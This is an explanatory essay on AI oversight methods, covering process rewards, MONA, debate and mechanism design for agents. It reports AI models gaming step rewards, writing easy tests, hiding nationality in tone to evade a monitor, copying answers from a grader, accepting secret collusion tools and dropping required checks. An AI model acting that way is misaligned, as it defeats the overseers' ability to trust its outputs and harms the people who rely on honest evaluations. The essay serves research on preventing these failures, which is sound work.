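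### What the final answer depends on

The method can improve the AI only if a person working with several copies of it does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely, since organisations often outperform individuals and the copies have no office politics. A ten per cent improvement would be enough for the AI to learn from.

Trusting the final answer also requires correct subanswers, a person who combines them properly, and an AI that has practised on the kinds of subquestion that come up as well as on the original questions. Small error rates in the subanswers add up, as they did across the rooms of the labyrinth. If a conclusion needs 64 independent facts, each right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 53% of the time.

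The AI could also slant its subanswers towards a conclusion it expects. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* describes a safeguard in which a model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, so irrelevant hints in the original question have less influence. But the fresh context may also leave out a constraint that appears only in the original question.

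Even if all this goes well, the trained AI answers in one go instead of splitting the question, and it may use shortcuts that nobody has examined. People have checked the steps that produced its training data, but not the steps behind its later answers.

### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Developers can also leave a task whole and score the quality of each step the model writes while working on it. This score is called a process reward, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final result. If two mistakes in a calculation cancel out, the solution earns the full outcome reward, but a process reward can penalise both mistakes.

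*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison on a language task. On primary-school problems, feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes led to similar rates of wrong final answers. But when the final answer was correct, the reasoning contained a mistake in 12.4% of cases for the best model trained on outcomes alone and 3.8% for the best one trained on steps. The human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Counting only the mistakes that both raters found gives 2.1% and 0.5%, and counting those that either found gives 22.8% and 7.1%.

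In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues moved on to harder mathematics and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They used these to train a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. For each problem, another model wrote many solutions, and the reward model picked the one whose steps it rated most likely to all be correct. This method solved 78.2% of 500 problems. On newer science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

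Lightman and colleagues concluded that the safer method was also the more capable one, at least in mathematics. However, they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well on it, so that model had no chance to learn the reward model's weaknesses.

### Step rewards in 2025 and 2026

Step rewards did not replace outcome rewards. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, tried process reward models early on and abandoned them, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that using a model as the judge inevitably led to reward hacking.

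Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) later demonstrated this hacking in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained models on step scores alone, and the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

Some loopholes come from how designers combine the step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when part of the reward was the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many tiny steps. If a solution has four correct steps and one wrong one, splitting the correct part into 19 steps raises the share from 80% to 95%. Under another formula, models put the whole solution into a single step, which counted as one correct step out of one. Some models also appended an unrelated problem they had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero.

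In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned process reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it began repeating the same critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, and the researchers had to tell the judge to check for repetition first.

With suitable safeguards, step rewards can still work well. *ScalePRM* trained a step-checking judge without using any correct answers. Models trained with this judge did better on competition mathematics than models rewarded for matching the correct answers.

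Many developers now reward both the steps and the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists code-writing systems that add step scores to test results, and one that bases the reward for reasoning on how the program runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that combined rewards are complicated to calibrate and may conflict. Some overall check still seems necessary, since *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that step feedback without global constraints can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long.

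Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so researchers are trying to do less of it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fifth of the step labels from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, along with labels for final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judge only for its overall verdict and finds that the judge also gets better at locating the first wrong step. This worked less well for agents that carry out tasks than for mathematics. An agent often fails because it left something out, such as checking whether a traveller needs a visa before booking a flight, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

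### Optimising one step at a time

Step rewards alone don't stop a model from planning across steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to take the actions that lead to the highest total reward, including later rewards. It can therefore learn to take a first step that looks acceptable and makes it easier to get a high score later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed this incentive by changing what each action is trained to maximise:

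- **Ordinary training:** the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for later steps
- **MONA:** the reward for this step plus an overseer's approval of it

In MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), the overseer bases approval of each step on how useful they expect it to be, without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can recognize in advance.

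In the first test environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was graded on those same tests. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the tests was weighted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose the model's code would pass 60% of the tests if the model wrote thorough ones, and all of them if it wrote easy ones.

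| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total that ordinary training maximises | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Reward that counts for the tests under MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them. As expected, the ordinary model in the experiment learned to write easy tests and earned more reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code, even though both models received the same scores from the judge.

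In the second environment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its tone. When applicants had identical finances, it described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one, then based its decision on that tone. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as it could have without information about nationality.

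The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and get both into the hole, but the MONA agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well.

The protection works only if approval does not depend on a step's actual consequences. In the loan environment, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because this improved the frozen copy's decisions.

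MONA doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. A model also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

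### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Breaking an argument into small steps doesn't help if a bad argument has so many steps that nobody can find the wrong one. This problem came up in experiments on debate, a method in which two AIs argue about an answer and a human judge settles one narrow point. For example, one AI might defend a large change to a program while the other looks for faults in it. They could narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library the company uses, and the judge could check this without understanding the rest of the code.

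In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with people in both roles. They found that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. Fast tests can show, without finding its factors, that such a number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime by arguing that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If it could always tell, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor, which is believed to be infeasible for numbers like this.

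The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range into smaller pieces, nearly all of which contain no factor. If there are a million pieces and one claim is false, a judge who checks 1,000 at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. An honest argument with a million correct steps would almost always look the same to this judge.

Barnes and Christiano found that the trick also worked on ordinary physics questions, so a judge who learned to distrust arguments about factors could still be fooled. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has probably introduced several false assumptions, and even the debater may not know which ones are false.

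Amplification has the same weakness, because a question can split into subquestions that no copy of the AI can answer reliably. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly or would remain valid despite a few mistakes. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

Writing out every step for inspection doesn't solve the problem either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may have a short route to an answer even when an explanation a person could follow is too long to produce.

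### Letting the critic answer with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, alone and in combination with the rest. The prover chooses a subclaim to examine and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right about the direction and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off the probability was. The process repeats on smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly.

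Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. One range does contain a factor, but neither AI can tell which. The estimator can recognize that exactly one claim is false, so it rejects the overall conclusion while giving each claim a 90% chance of being true.

The prover must now find a mistake in these probabilities. If it picks a range at random and marks 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. The prover can gain on average only if it can locate the flaw, and in that case the estimator can use the prover's abilities to improve its estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable estimator always exists and needs computation comparable to the prover's.

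An honest prover can also win, provided it can answer every subclaim it relies on and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small chances of error in the subclaims can't add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4% chance of changing. But if a proof needs 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain an error.

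If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. But many correct proofs are long and depend on every step, so this restriction could exclude a lot of valuable work.

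The estimator may also need a lot of computation. The bound on its computation includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks with each level. With the drug example's level of stability and a depth of five, it is 1/4,096, so the estimator has to be accurate enough for such a small difference to matter.

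The guarantee covers the average over a range of questions, not each one, and it assumes the person's final judgement is correct. A correction in July 2026 fixed an error in the original definition of stability. The result is a theorem, and it is not yet known whether training real models this way produces players as good as the theorem requires.

### From good parts to a good whole

A judge can correctly approve each part of a solution and still miss a fault in how the parts fit together. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes a training method that depends on this not happening too often. A highly capable planner splits a task into subtasks, and an AI of roughly human ability solves and judges each one. The planner then assembles the results, and a separate program checks whether the complete solution is correct. People update the human-level AI as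 their values change.

The method assumes that a planner rewarded for subtask solutions that match human values will also learn to combine them in ways that match those values, a hypothesis Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation. Their own example shows how it could fail. An agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group, using functions for asking a person for their favourite restaurants, finding a restaurant everyone likes, and booking a table. All three are harmless. A good plan asks everyone, finds a restaurant they all like and books it, but the agent could instead book every restaurant anyone mentions and only then look for one in common, which could mean 15 bookings for five people with three favourites each.

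Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how the planner may combine parts. In this example, a ban on nested loops would have prevented the extra bookings. They also suggest keeping subtasks fairly complex, so that combining them takes less difficult logic, and asking the human-level AI to judge a summary of the whole plan.

They argue that their method makes specification gaming harder because every part has to pass inspection. The MONA experiments give a reason to doubt this, because the planner's reward includes the correctness of the final result. The planner could learn to choose parts that look good separately and earn a high final score when combined in an unintended way. In the published sketch of the algorithm, the planner's reward also includes the sum of the parts' scores, so it might earn more simply by creating more parts.

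Mai and colleagues have not yet run experiments. They propose a test on risky tasks where experts can judge a complete solution but non-experts can't. Non-experts would give feedback only on the parts, and experts would then assess the whole. If the experts found many harmful solutions made of approved parts, the hypothesis would fail for that kind of task. A good result would be encouraging, but it would not show what happens when the planner is more capable than any expert.

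### What happens to gaming and capability

Judging steps works best against loopholes that are visible in a single action. When o3 copied answers from the grader's folder instead of searching a log, an outcome reward would have given it full reward, but a judge who saw the command could have penalised it. MONA also protects against plans spread over several steps, even ones the overseer wouldn't have recognised. The model still has an incentive to make each step look better than it is, so the method's success depends on how hard the judge is to fool.

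How much capability a model loses when people judge its steps depends on whether they can recognise a good one. In mathematics they often can, and step-level judgement has sometimes improved performance there. Making reasoning readable can involve a small trade-off. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced performance.

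The loss in performance could be much larger where the best move looks like a mistake. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had difficulty learning it, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. But a strategy that people don't understand might equally do harm by exploiting a flaw in the reward, and an overseer may be unable to tell the difference.

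For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected that developers could detect and correct gaming before it did serious harm. That looks less certain after OpenAI took more than two months to notice its models exploiting an internal system.

An overseer who can't judge a step could ask someone better informed, for example by setting up a prediction market in which traders bet on how well the step will turn out. This would let the model learn strategies that the overseer could not evaluate alone. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the traders would have interests of their own. In the loan example, a trader who noticed the hidden nationality would make money by predicting a high score and would have no reason to tell the overseer why.

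## Setting rules for agents with goals of their own

Traders in a prediction market want to make money, and the developers who run the market can't give them a different goal. The same is true when agents work for different owners, such as when one company's AI agent buys computing time from another's. Difference rewards work for a team because its designer sets every agent's reward, but when agents bring their own goals, the designer can set only the rules for how they interact.

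Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose rules for agents with goals of their own, and it mixes the top-down and bottom-up approaches. The designer starts with an outcome for the whole group, such as giving each machine to whoever has the most valuable use for it. The agents then produce that outcome through their own choices, using information the designer may not have.

### What purely local choice can cost

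A 1920 example from the economist Arthur Pigou shows what can happen without such rules. Many drivers travel from a suburb to a railway station and can take either of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver chooses it and the journey takes everyone an hour. If the drivers split evenly, those on the wide road would still need an hour, but the others would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes and nobody would be worse off.

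In a road network, the price of anarchy is the average journey time in the worst equilibrium of selfish choices, divided by the lowest average that a central planner could achieve. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it can't exceed 4/3 in a road network of any size if the delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. It can be much higher if delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, it would stay fast until it was nearly full, and selfish choices would make the average journey about 3.5 times as long as necessary.

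Adding a road can also make everyone's journey longer, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose there are two routes, each with one wide section that takes an hour and one narrow section that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly and need 90 minutes. The authorities then build a link that takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow sections and skip both wide ones. Every driver takes it, and the journey now lasts two hours, a problem that testing the link alone would not reveal.

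A toll can fix Pigou's example. When half the drivers use the narrow road, each one delays the others by a total of half an hour. If the toll is worth half an hour of a driver's time, a driver on the narrow road spends 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30, which equals the hour on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching. The toll makes drivers account for their effect on everyone else, as a difference reward does for a team. But the authorities can set it correctly only if they know how much drivers value their time, and drivers who expect to pay have a reason to lie about that.

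### Making honesty the best choice

In 1960, Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every set of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, 2007). In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets what and who pays.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting its private information truthfully. In the stronger version, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other agents report. The weaker, Bayesian version requires only that it be best on average when the other agents are truthful too.

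The sealed-bid auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961 meets the stronger standard. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent values an hour on a machine at 9. If the best rival bid is 8, the agent wins by bidding 9 and pays 8, and a different winning bid wouldn't change the price. If the best rival bid is 10, the agent could win by bidding 11, but it would pay 10 for an hour it values at 9.

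There are endless possible mechanisms, with any number of rounds and kinds of message. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. It states that the outcomes of any equilibrium of any mechanism can also be produced by an incentive-compatible mechanism in which agents simply report their private information. An equilibrium is a situation where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

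Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain the reasoning. Suppose each agent's equilibrium strategy in some auction is to bid half of what the item is worth to it. A designer can build a new mechanism that asks each agent for its true value and submits half of that as its bid. An agent that lied would only change the bid submitted for it, and it could have made that different bid in the original auction but had no reason to.

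To prove that no mechanism can achieve some outcome, a theorist therefore has to rule out only those in which honesty is an equilibrium. The principle is less helpful for building a real system. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, points out that it guarantees an equilibrium in which agents are honest, but there may be others with worse outcomes. It also doesn't show that real agents, human or artificial, will find the honest equilibrium.

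### What no set of rules can do

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that, under certain conditions, the only rule for choosing one option for a group that always makes honesty a dominant strategy is a dictatorship, in which one particular agent's first choice always wins. As Novikov states the conditions, there must be a finite number of options, at least three, the agents may rank them in any order without ties, and every option must win for some combination of rankings.

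Suppose nine agents vote on three maintenance schedules, and the schedule with the most votes wins. Four agents prefer X and three prefer Y. The other two like Z best, then Y, then X. If everyone votes honestly, X wins with four votes. But if the two supporters of Z vote for Y instead, Y wins by five votes to four, and they get a schedule they prefer to X. The theorem implies that changing the voting rule can't remove every opportunity to gain by voting dishonestly without making one agent a dictator.

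Rules can avoid this problem when one of the conditions doesn't hold. With only two options, an ordinary majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Some rules also remove the reason to lie when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose three people want a room at 18, 20 and 22 °C, and each is less happy the further the temperature is from their favourite. If the thermostat uses the average, the person who prefers 22 can report 28 and get exactly 22. If it uses the median, the same lie leaves the temperature at 20. Where money is available, the rules can also charge agents for the effects of what they report.

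Money doesn't solve everything, though. Consider one seller and one buyer of a single item, each of whom knows only their own valuation. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the two valuations are independent, that each can fall anywhere within a range, and that the two ranges overlap. They proved that no mechanism can then have all of these properties:

- honesty is an equilibrium
- both sides expect to gain, or at least not to lose, by taking part
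- nobody outside provides a subsidy
- the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does

Suppose two AI agents negotiate over an hour of computing time, and each agent's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. They name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In the best equilibrium, a seller with a valuation of $0.40 asks for about $0.52, and a buyer with a valuation of $0.60 offers about $0.48. They don't trade, although a price of $0.50 would have benefited both.

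In this equilibrium, the agents trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least $0.25 higher than the seller's. They therefore miss about 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary mechanism without a subsidy does better on average. A subsidy could make every worthwhile trade happen, but it would have to be at least $0.17 per pair of traders, which is as much as the average pair would gain from trading.

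More skilful negotiation wouldn't help, since the theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly. But the theorem wouldn't apply if the agents could prove their valuations to each other, because it requires valuations to be private. Its conclusion can also fail when only a few valuations are possible. If the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

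### An auction that two losers can beat

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, or VCG, extends Vickrey's design to several items. It gives the items to whichever bidders make the total of the winning bids as high as possible. Each winner then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = the most the others could have had without this bidder − what the others actually get

A Vickrey auction calculates each winner's price from the other bidders' bids, so a bidder can't lower its own price by misreporting its values. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom set out the proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy and gives the items to those who value them most.

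Suppose a cloud provider auctions two servers. Agent A needs both for its job and values the pair at 10. Agents B and C each want one server and value it at 3.

| A's bid for both | B's bid for one | C's bid for one | Winners | Payments | Real value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | A | A pays 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | B and C | B pays 7, C pays 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | B and C | Nobody pays | 6 |

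With honest bids, A wins both servers and pays 6, because the servers would have been worth 3 each to B and C. If only B raises its bid, to 10, B and C win, but B pays 7 for a server worth 3 to it. So B has no reason to lie alone, which is consistent with the theorem.

If C also bids 10, B's price falls to zero. Without B, the others could have had a value of 10, and with B present, C's server already counts as 10, so B's presence takes nothing from them. C's price is zero for the same reason, so each agent's false bid eliminates the other's price. Both agents now gain 3, the provider loses its revenue of 6, and the real value of the result falls from 10 to 6.

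The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because the bidders colluded. It compares one bidder's options while everyone else's bids stay fixed. Ausubel and Milgrom add that one bidder can carry out the same scheme alone by entering the auction under two names. The owner of an AI agent could easily do this by starting another copy at almost no cost.

The flaw appears here because one server is useless to A without the other. If A valued each server at 5, B and C would each have to pay 5 after bidding 10, and the scheme would lose them money. Ausubel and Milgrom show that this kind of collusion by losing bidders is never profitable if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. If even one bidder needs a combination, the collusion can be profitable for some valuations of the other bidders. Many computing jobs need several resources at once, so a provider can't safely assume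 the flaw won't arise.

Under fairly weak conditions, VCG is the only mechanism of its kind that makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, always gives the items to those who value them most, and charges losing bidders nothing. A designer who wants protection from collusion has to give up one of these properties, for example by selling the two servers only as a pair, even when separate buyers would value them more.

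### AI agents that collude

Researchers found collusion among simple learning programs before language models became capable agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which independent learning algorithms competed by setting prices. The algorithms couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. In 2024, Fish and colleagues reported collusive pricing by language models.

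Language models also tend to accept offers to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, put four agents in a game and offered one of them a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a strategic hint, such as advice never to challenge the partner's bluffs. When offering the tool, the researchers said it was secret and unfair to the other players. The tool worked only if both agents agreed to use it, and neither faced a penalty for refusing.

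Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging the unfairness. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording. A safety test that labels the tools unfair may therefore measure a model's reaction to the warning more than its willingness to collude.

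The agents' instructions explained some of this behaviour. After the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time, down from 100%. But GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, and all eight open-weight models behaved as before. One model's refusals could also block many alliances. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted. Claude always declined, so only 3% of those alliances formed.

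In separate trials with four small models, partners with a working tool coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in the scores. One was a bluffing game, and the other combined competition for apples with shared work to keep a river clean. A model might reasonably treat a tool that the game offers as part of the game, particularly when the game rewards lying. The acceptance rates show that most of these models don't treat unfairness to other players as a reason to refuse, but they don't predict how often agents would form cartels in a real market.

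Agents can also collude without any offer, when the feedback they receive rewards it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that work together for ten rounds. In each round, both complete a task and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log, but the logs typically run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000. The rule therefore requires both agents to reject every time.

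After each verdict, the agents learn whether it matched the true quality of the work, which is correct 87% of the time. Each matching verdict earns 10 points, so an agent that follows the rule averages 1.3 points per verdict and an agent that always accepts averages 8.7. The agents begin by rejecting the work, repeatedly learn that their verdicts were wrong, and write notes to themselves that relax the rule. In an earlier study by Shi and colleagues, agents ended up accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of interactions across ten models.

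This form of collusion needs no plot. The designers wrote one rule and rewarded its violation. The obvious repair is an extra penalty for accepting bad work, but Luo and colleagues show that the right size depends on how competent the agents are. On a scale where a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, rejecting becomes the better choice only if the extra penalty exceeds

(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

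where p is the chance that the work is correct. The penalty must be above 11 when p is 87%, 36 when it is 95%, and 196 when it is 99%. The better the agents become at their tasks, the more they gain by not checking.

The researchers instead trained a model, Qwen3.6-27B, with rewards that depend on evidence. If the log has arrived, the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. If it hasn't, the reward is 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work turns out to be good. Training used six-round interactions. In new ten-round interactions, the share of rounds in which both agents wrongly accepted fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks.

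When the message limit allowed agents to send the log, acceptances backed by a log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, so the trained agents hadn't simply learned to reject everything. They also followed the rule when paired with an untrained agent that accepted without evidence. However, the training relied on a program that could check exactly whether the log had arrived, and a rule such as "review the code carefully" has no equally simple check.

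### Sanctions, informers and market rules

While *PROVE* changes the agents, other researchers would leave them as they are and change the institutions around them. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that checking each agent separately isn't enough, because agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion together. They propose a "governance graph", a public set of rules that specifies who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how reviewers handle evidence. They aim to make following the rules each agent's best choice, whatever its private goals.

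*Institutional AI* is persuasive about where the problem lies, and the VCG example supports its argument, since neither B nor C could collude alone. But it is a theoretical proposal. The graph is itself a global specification, which designers can get wrong, and the agents that enforce it need reasons to do so honestly.

Human markets offer more specific tools against collusion. Idowu and colleagues sort them into sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggest equivalents for AI, such as lowering a colluding agent's reward, removing its private channels or excluding it from valuable transactions. They also describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which learning algorithms set prices on competing platforms, and platforms were penalized for charging more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero.

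Sanctions work only if the offending agent remains identifiable. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could alter a banned agent slightly and release it under a new name. It may also be impossible to tell whether two agents coordinated deliberately or learned separately that high prices were profitable. Severe penalties could discourage useful cooperation, because whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on who else it affects.

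Leniency programmes give cartel members a reason to report each other. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received immunity from a fine of about €1.2 billion. AI platforms could similarly protect the first agent to report a scheme and give less protection to those that report later. In the server auction, B would then have to consider that C might report it. This works only if the two agents decide separately and the penalty affects their decisions. Two copies of one model working for the same owner might have no reason to report each other.

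Changing the market can remove the opportunity to collude. Members of a cartel can see one another's bids in an open auction and punish anyone who breaks the agreement, but in a sealed auction a member can secretly undercut the others and win. Idowu and colleagues also cite a case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to, because competitors could use the announcements as signals. But sealed bids don't protect VCG from collusion, because B and C each benefit from the other's high bid and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

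### Paying the auditor

Every scheme that relies on punishment needs somebody to catch offenders, and that agent has incentives too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver, which is tempted to give a convincing wrong answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to check it. Checking costs the auditor something, and it earns a reward for each error it catches. At the point where neither can gain by changing its behaviour:

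- **how often the solver is honest** = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)
- **how often the auditor checks** = solver's gain from cheating / (solver's reward for honesty − its reward when caught)

Suppose the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses 2 for a false alarm. The solver is then honest 75% of the time. If the solver gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 when caught, the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the solver's punishment to 8 reduces the auditor's checks to 12.5% of answers, and the solver still cheats a quarter of the time. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 20 instead increases the solver's honesty to about 86%.

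The balance point is also unstable, so agents that learn gradually may never settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that monitors the results and keeps adjusting the rewards, using a table of how much a human designer values each outcome. In their toy version, a correct answer that passes unflagged is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

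A small coding team based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained in this way produced up to 52% fewer hallucinations than the best alternatives tested. On a separate coding benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with fixed rewards. Adjusting the rewards makes it harder for the solver to exploit one particular weakness in its auditor. But the controller still optimises the designer's table, so a mistake in the table would remain. The solver and auditor might also learn to cooperate against the controller.

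An agent can also corrupt its own evaluation. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a supplier, and a language model later reads the adviser's report to set the adviser's pay. The adviser then has a reason to write whatever the model rates highly. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes letting the report influence the choice of supplier but not the judgement that sets the adviser's pay. That judgement could come from hidden tests or a later audit.

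When the separation is imperfect, honest advice remains the best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more reward an honest report gets than a dishonest one under an independent evaluation. D is the adviser's own stake in the decision, L is how much its reward can vary with the evaluation, and ε is how far its report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations. Suppose γ is 5, D is 2 and L is 10. Honesty is safe if ε is 0.1, because 5 is more than 4, but not if ε is 0.2, because 5 is less than 6.

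Multiplying all payments by ten would fix the second case, since 50 is more than 42. If ε were 0.3, no increase would be enough, because higher pay also increases the gain from influencing the evaluator. Della Penna says that the separation doesn't prevent collusion. Two advisers could still agree to support each other's reports.

### Central rules and negotiated ones

Designers could also let agents negotiate their own rules. The agents have information that a central designer lacks, such as what a server is worth to them or which deadlines can move, and a bad local rule harms fewer people than a bad global one. But the impossibility theorems still apply to negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result covers every form of voluntary bargaining between a buyer and a seller with private valuations.

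A negotiated rule also serves whoever takes part in the negotiation, so local agreement is poor evidence that it suits anyone else. For example, B and C would both approve of a rule that they should each bid 10, even though it would leave A and the cloud provider, who weren't asked, worse off.

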